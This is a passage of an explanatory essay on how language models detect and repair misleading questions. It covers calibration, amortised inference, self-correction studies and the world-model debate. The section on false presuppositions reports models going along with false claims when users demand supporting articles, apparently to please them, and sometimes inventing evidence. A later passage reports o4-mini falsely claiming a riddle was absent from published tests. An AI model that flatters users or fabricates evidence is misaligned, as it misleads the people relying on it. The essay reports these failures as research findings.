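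Wang and colleagues also proved a version of this result for a simplified learning system. The answer to each question is +1 or −1, and the size of the system's output serves as its confidence. On some questions the surface features predict the answer 99% of the time, and on the rest they don't help predict it. As the training data grow, the system's confidence on new questions approaches 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 for the first kind and 0 for the second. A confidence threshold therefore filters out guesses but misses the 1% of questions of the first kind on which the association is wrong.

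The theorem covers only confidence read from the output, so a detector with other information might succeed. The experiments were also about facts, and simulating a stranger's life wouldn't reveal where he was born. A system would have to look it up or notice that it had never seen his name. But the results show why confidence is a poor guide in the car wash case, since it tends to be highest where the association is strongest.

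### Learning what a simulation would show

The argument assumes a fixed set of features, but training can add new ones. A network trained on many pairs like the car wash and the gift card, each with the right answer, can learn a feature for whether the errand needs the car.

Someone could get the right answers by simulating a million trips, then train a network to predict them in one quick step. This is an example of amortised inference, which *Deep Amortized Inference for Probabilistic Programs* (2016) defines as using solutions to earlier problems to solve later ones faster. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) describes it as "learning to do inference" and distinguishes it from learning a model of the world.

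Amortised inference has a limit, which a small example shows. Suppose that training covers only the first three of these cases.

| Errand | Where the car is | Right answer | In training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wash the car | At home | Drive | Yes |
| Buy a gift card | At home | Walk | Yes |
| Buy a gift card | At the car wash | Walk | Yes |
| Wash the car | At the car wash | Walk | No |

A network that learns "washing means driving" gets the first three cases right and the fourth wrong, and nothing makes it less confident about the fourth. Another network might learn to answer "drive" only if the errand is washing and the car is at home, which is always right. Both rules fit the training data equally well. A simulation that tracks the man and the car doesn't need an example of the fourth case to get it right.

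Ko and Domke (2026) note in *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference* that amortised methods usually handle one statistical model or a narrow family of them, and often need retraining for others. They trained a single network that takes a description of the statistical model along with the data, and it gave competitive results across many different models. But the description has to use component types the network can handle.

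The argument that misleading associations can't be detected without simulation is therefore strong for new combinations and weak for familiar kinds of trick. Language models fit this pattern. *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (2023) reports that GPT-4 largely avoided the tempting errors even on new variants of the Moses question, such as where on their bodies whales have gills. Three years later, much stronger models got the car wash question wrong.

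### What a warning is worth

Even a good detector can do harm if the system cannot check the flagged questions. Suppose 20 of 1,000 questions are tricky and the quick answer is wrong on exactly those. A detector catches 95% of the tricky questions and wrongly flags 5% of the ordinary ones. It flags 0.95 × 20 = 19 tricky questions and 0.05 × 980 = 49 ordinary ones, for a total of 68.

| What the system does with the 68 flagged answers | Errors in 1,000 |
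|---|---|
| Keeps them | 20 |
| Flips each to the opposite answer | 50 |
| Checks them with a method that is right 80% of the time | About 15 |
| Checks them with a perfect method | 1 |

Flipping the flagged answers corrects 19, spoils 49 and leaves the one tricky question that the detector missed still wrong, which makes 50 errors. Flipping helps only if more than half of the flagged answers are wrong, and here only 28% are. For flipping to help, the false-alarm rate would have to be below 0.95 × 20/980, or about 1.9%. Checking the flagged questions helps if the check is right on more than about 72% of them.

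The same detector would look excellent on a test with 500 tricky and 500 ordinary questions, where flipping answers would cut the errors from 500 to 50. A model that treats every question as a trick behaves much like the system that flips its answers. Fascendini and colleagues observed this behavior with their riddle look-alikes.

### How sure language models are

Language models' stated confidence contains information. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2025 or earlier. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. Like people, they were most overconfident on hard tests and often underconfident on easy ones.

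One of these tests asked a model to guess the age at which someone would die, given the person's sex and current age, and to state how likely the guess was to be within a set number of years. When the guess had to be within one year, the models stated 34.2% on average, but the true chance was 9.6%. Over the whole test, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 3.7 points for reasoning models and 15.0 points for the others. Reasoning models did clearly better, but tricky questions look easy, while the difficulty here is obvious because being right to within one year is harder than being right to within 20.

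The most accurate model isn't always the best calibrated. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate, but Claude Opus 4.6 had the best calibration score. Solving a problem can also make a model's calibration worse. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compares models' confidence before and after they solve a problem, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was substantially less well calibrated on logic questions after solving them.

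Disagreement between a model's answers may be a better warning. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, reworded maths problems in seven ways without changing their meaning and measured how often a model's answers disagreed. They defined a problem's difficulty as the share of other models that got it wrong. Disagreement correlated with difficulty at 0.53 to 0.56, while the model's uncertainty about each next piece of text correlated at only about 0.25. Disagreement tracked difficulty even among problems the model had answered correctly. For example, Qwen3-8B answered one original problem correctly but only two of its seven rewordings.

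Disagreement between answers to reworded versions of a question can reveal a misleading association without simulation, but only if rewording disturbs whatever produced the answer. Any faithful rewording of the car-wash question still mentions a short distance. In Wunderlich's repeated tries, most models gave the wrong answer, "walk", every time, so there was no disagreement to detect.

Models also have trouble judging their own answers. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that when a model got a question wrong, it assigned about as much confidence to its own answer as to the correct one. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models were more confident in an answer they had given than in one from a user, whether or not it was right. Using a second network trained on text to judge the answers isn't a reliable solution, since the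 one Nye and colleagues added to GPT-3 barely helped.

Some evidence suggests that language models have a signal like the one De Neys proposes in people. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) defines conflict as a network encoding two competing answers about equally strongly. When the instructions gave priority to the user, models adopted the user's suggestion in 39% of low-conflict cases and 53% of high-conflict ones. Conflict of this kind is a useful signal, but it would be absent if the network strongly encoded only the misleading answer.

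To be useful, a signal also has to change what the model does. According to *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026), accuracy generally rose with stated confidence in nine models, but low confidence didn't consistently lead to more reasoning. Several open-weight models wrote more when they were confident.

### False assumptions in the question

The Moses question rests on a false assumption, and many ordinary questions do too. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, turned about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge into queries ranging from neutral questions to demands for an article with evidence that the claim was true. Enabling or increasing reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 points. With reasoning, models still failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims, and 37% to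 70% when the demands were most forceful.

The researchers read the reasoning behind 240 failures by two open-weight models. In 57% of them, the model had expressed uncertainty before supporting the false claim. Usually it then made small errors while gathering supporting evidence, and later steps relied on those errors. In about 12% of the failures it invented evidence.

So models often expressed doubt but still made the error. But the researchers analysed only failures, and models may express just as much doubt about true claims. Some of these failures also have little to do with detection. Models challenged a false claim less often when a user demanded an article about it. The demand didn't make the claim more plausible, so the models probably treated agreement as what the user wanted.

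### A second look without feedback

A model could use its doubts by reviewing its own answer. Early results were discouraging, as in Huang and colleagues' 2023 paper, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026), Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues asked five models to answer, review and revise, without telling them whether the first answer was right. They found that the effect depended on the task.

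One task was to choose "true" or "false" for each variable in a logical formula to make the formula true. Finding a solution is hard, but checking one only requires putting in the values. Another task was a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The table gives the changes for four of the models as percentages of all questions.

| Model | Formulas: wrong to right | Formulas: right to wrong | Multiple choice: wrong to right | Multiple choice: right to wrong |
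|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 32.5 | 2.1 | 8.5 | 9.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9 | 0.0 | 12.8 | 13.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.5 | 0.4 | 7.0 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 2.9 |

On the formulas, the models could carry out an exact check in writing, and they changed almost no correct answers to wrong ones. On the multiple-choice questions, two of the four models introduced more errors than they corrected. This contrast is close to the difference between checking the flagged answers and flipping them. Across subtasks of the larger test that included these questions, the gains were also greater where answers were easier to verify, although other language models rated how easy they were to verify.

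Training seems to explain part of the difficulty. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own reply. The "blind spot" is the relative drop in accuracy when the error is in the model's own reply. A model that reached the right answer in 80% of cases with the user's error but only 28% with its own would have a blind spot of 1 − 28/80, or 65%. The average for 14 models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Training on 5,306 examples of correction reduced the blind spot by 76% in the model tested, and adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3% on average.

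*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) also reports that ordinary models often recover from errors planted in their reasoning. These results show that some failures to correct mistakes are easy to fix. But a planted error such as 1 + 1 = 3 isn't one the model found convincing. When Tsui showed models their own mistakes as if a user had made them, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

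More recent models still often notice a problem without fixing it. Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *AhaPro*, gave 11 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, 400 picture puzzles that stand for words or phrases. When a model noted in its written reasoning that a clue conflicted with its current answer, it failed to revise effectively in 33% to 67% of cases, depending on the model. Models also dropped between 8% and 60% of the better interpretations they found. Removing the earlier reasoning made models less likely to keep a wrong answer, but only slightly more likely to find the right one. Language models helped label the reasoning, so these percentages are approximate.

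### "Illusions of reflection"

Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, removed the need for detection and tested only repair. They asked eight models to supply four trick questions like the bat-and-ball puzzle. Each question needed a tempting wrong answer and one correct answer, and the models couldn't copy questions from the published tests. In half of the sessions the models had to invent the questions, and in the other half they had to find existing ones.

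Three language models graded each question, and a question failed if any of them found a fault. The original model was then told which questions had failed. It explained why, wrote advice for itself and tried again. The researchers compared three forms of advice with a plain instruction to replace the failed questions.

| Task | Sessions | Valid at first | Valid after another attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
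| Invent new questions | 32 | 17% | 28% |
| Find existing questions | 32 | 29% | 60% |
| Both | 64 | 23% | 44% |

Of 567 failed retries, 484 (85%) had the same type of fault as before. A few faults were very common, so the researchers estimated that chance alone would produce about 75%. Two of the three forms of advice worked no better than the plain instruction, but having the model explain its failure helped somewhat more.

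In one session, o4-mini chose a riddle about lily pads that double every day. It falsely wrote that the riddle was widely shared but not part of the published tests. After learning that the question had failed, it chose the riddle again and gave the same justification. It had repeated the rule without checking whether the riddle broke it.

Weatherhead and colleagues conclude that much of the improvement came from having another chance. That seems right for the plain retries, but the extra benefit from explanations suggests that they helped too. The graders also agreed only moderately with human raters. The paper reports that reasoning models improved less than the others, but its figures for each model give an average gain of about 22 points for both groups. Even after a warning about each failed question, the models often repeated the fault, much like the people who answered "10 cents" again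 after reading that it was wrong.

### Training a model to check itself

Training could give models practice in checking if they lack it. *Thinker* (Chung, Du and Fu, 2025) trained two small models on maths problems in four stages.

1. The model gives a quick answer in no more than 1,000 tokens, or pieces of text.
2. It decides whether that answer is right, using up to 6,000 tokens.
3. If it decides that the answer is wrong, it tries again at length.
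4. During training, if the new answer is correct, it writes a short summary of the solution.

Each stage has its own reward. If *p* is the share of recent quick answers that were correct, the model earns 1 − *p* for accepting a right answer and *p* for rejecting a wrong one. Always accepting and always rejecting both earn *p*(1 − *p*) on average. Perfect judgment earns twice as much, so the model has to tell right answers from wrong ones to do well.

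This reward has a weakness when quick answers are nearly always right. The detector that caught 95% of tricky questions with 5% false alarms would earn 95% of the maximum reward, even though 49 of its 68 warnings were false. How much harm those false warnings did would depend on the third stage, where Chung and colleagues tell the model that its first answer was incorrect. This is always true in training, but in use it is false whenever the second stage has rejected a right answer.

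Average accuracy rose from 25.6% with ordinary training to 27.3% for one model, and from 45.9% to 51.0% for the other. In an earlier version of the paper, which has slightly different figures, removing the summaries lowered the accuracy of the first model's quick answers from 26.75% to 24.84% but hardly changed its final accuracy. The summaries apparently moved some of the benefit of slow reasoning into the quick answers, which is a form of amortisation.

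The gains are modest, and the experiments used models with only 1.5 billion parameters. Maths is also a favourable subject, because a model can often check an answer by working through it again. The researchers didn't test whether the second stage could recognise a new kind of misleading question.

### Are explicit world models necessary?

Some researchers think that more training of this kind won't solve the underlying problem. In his 2022 essay *Noam Chomsky and GPT-3*, Marcus argues that language models learn how words relate to one another but not how language relates to the world. He and Ernest Davis want AI systems to start with representations of space, time and causality. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, also wants systems that predict the results of possible actions before choosing one, but he expects them to learn their world models, largely from video and other sensory data.

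Others expect larger models, better training and written reasoning to be enough. They argue that training a network to predict text and solve problems already rewards it for tracking the situation, and that each failure provides examples for further training. Tsui's blind spot shrank quickly, which supports this view. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys research that fits either side. Some researchers blame the goal of predicting the next piece of text or the lack of physical experience, while others are trying to reduce the errors with prompts and further training.

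The two positions lead to different predictions.

| | If explicit world models are necessary | If scale, training and written reasoning are enough |
|---|---|---|
| New kinds of trick | Keep catching models until training covers them | Catch each generation less often |
| Training on known tricks | Improves those cases but causes false alarms elsewhere | Improves tricky and ordinary cases together |
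| Adding an exact simulator | Keeps helping even the best models | Helps less and less on questions of ordinary size |

Marcus's 2022 examples of model failures are out of date. For instance, GPT-3 might lose track of a hundred pennies after someone removed three, but current models handle this easily. The best models also beat individual people on the easy questions in Humanity's First Exam. But models that had long since stopped making the bat-and-ball error still got the car wash question wrong, and all ten models on CORE-100 applied constraints that weren't there. A fair test would use new combinations, written after a model's training ended, and pair each tricky question with an ordinary one.

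Even that test wouldn't show whether a successful model had used simulation. The network trained on Othello built an internal record of the board, although nobody gave it one. If larger language models do the same for everyday situations, scale could be enough because it produces simulation inside the network. LeCun could accept that outcome more easily than Marcus, who predicted in 2022 that systems like GPT-3 would never develop a coherent understanding of the world, however much text they learned from.
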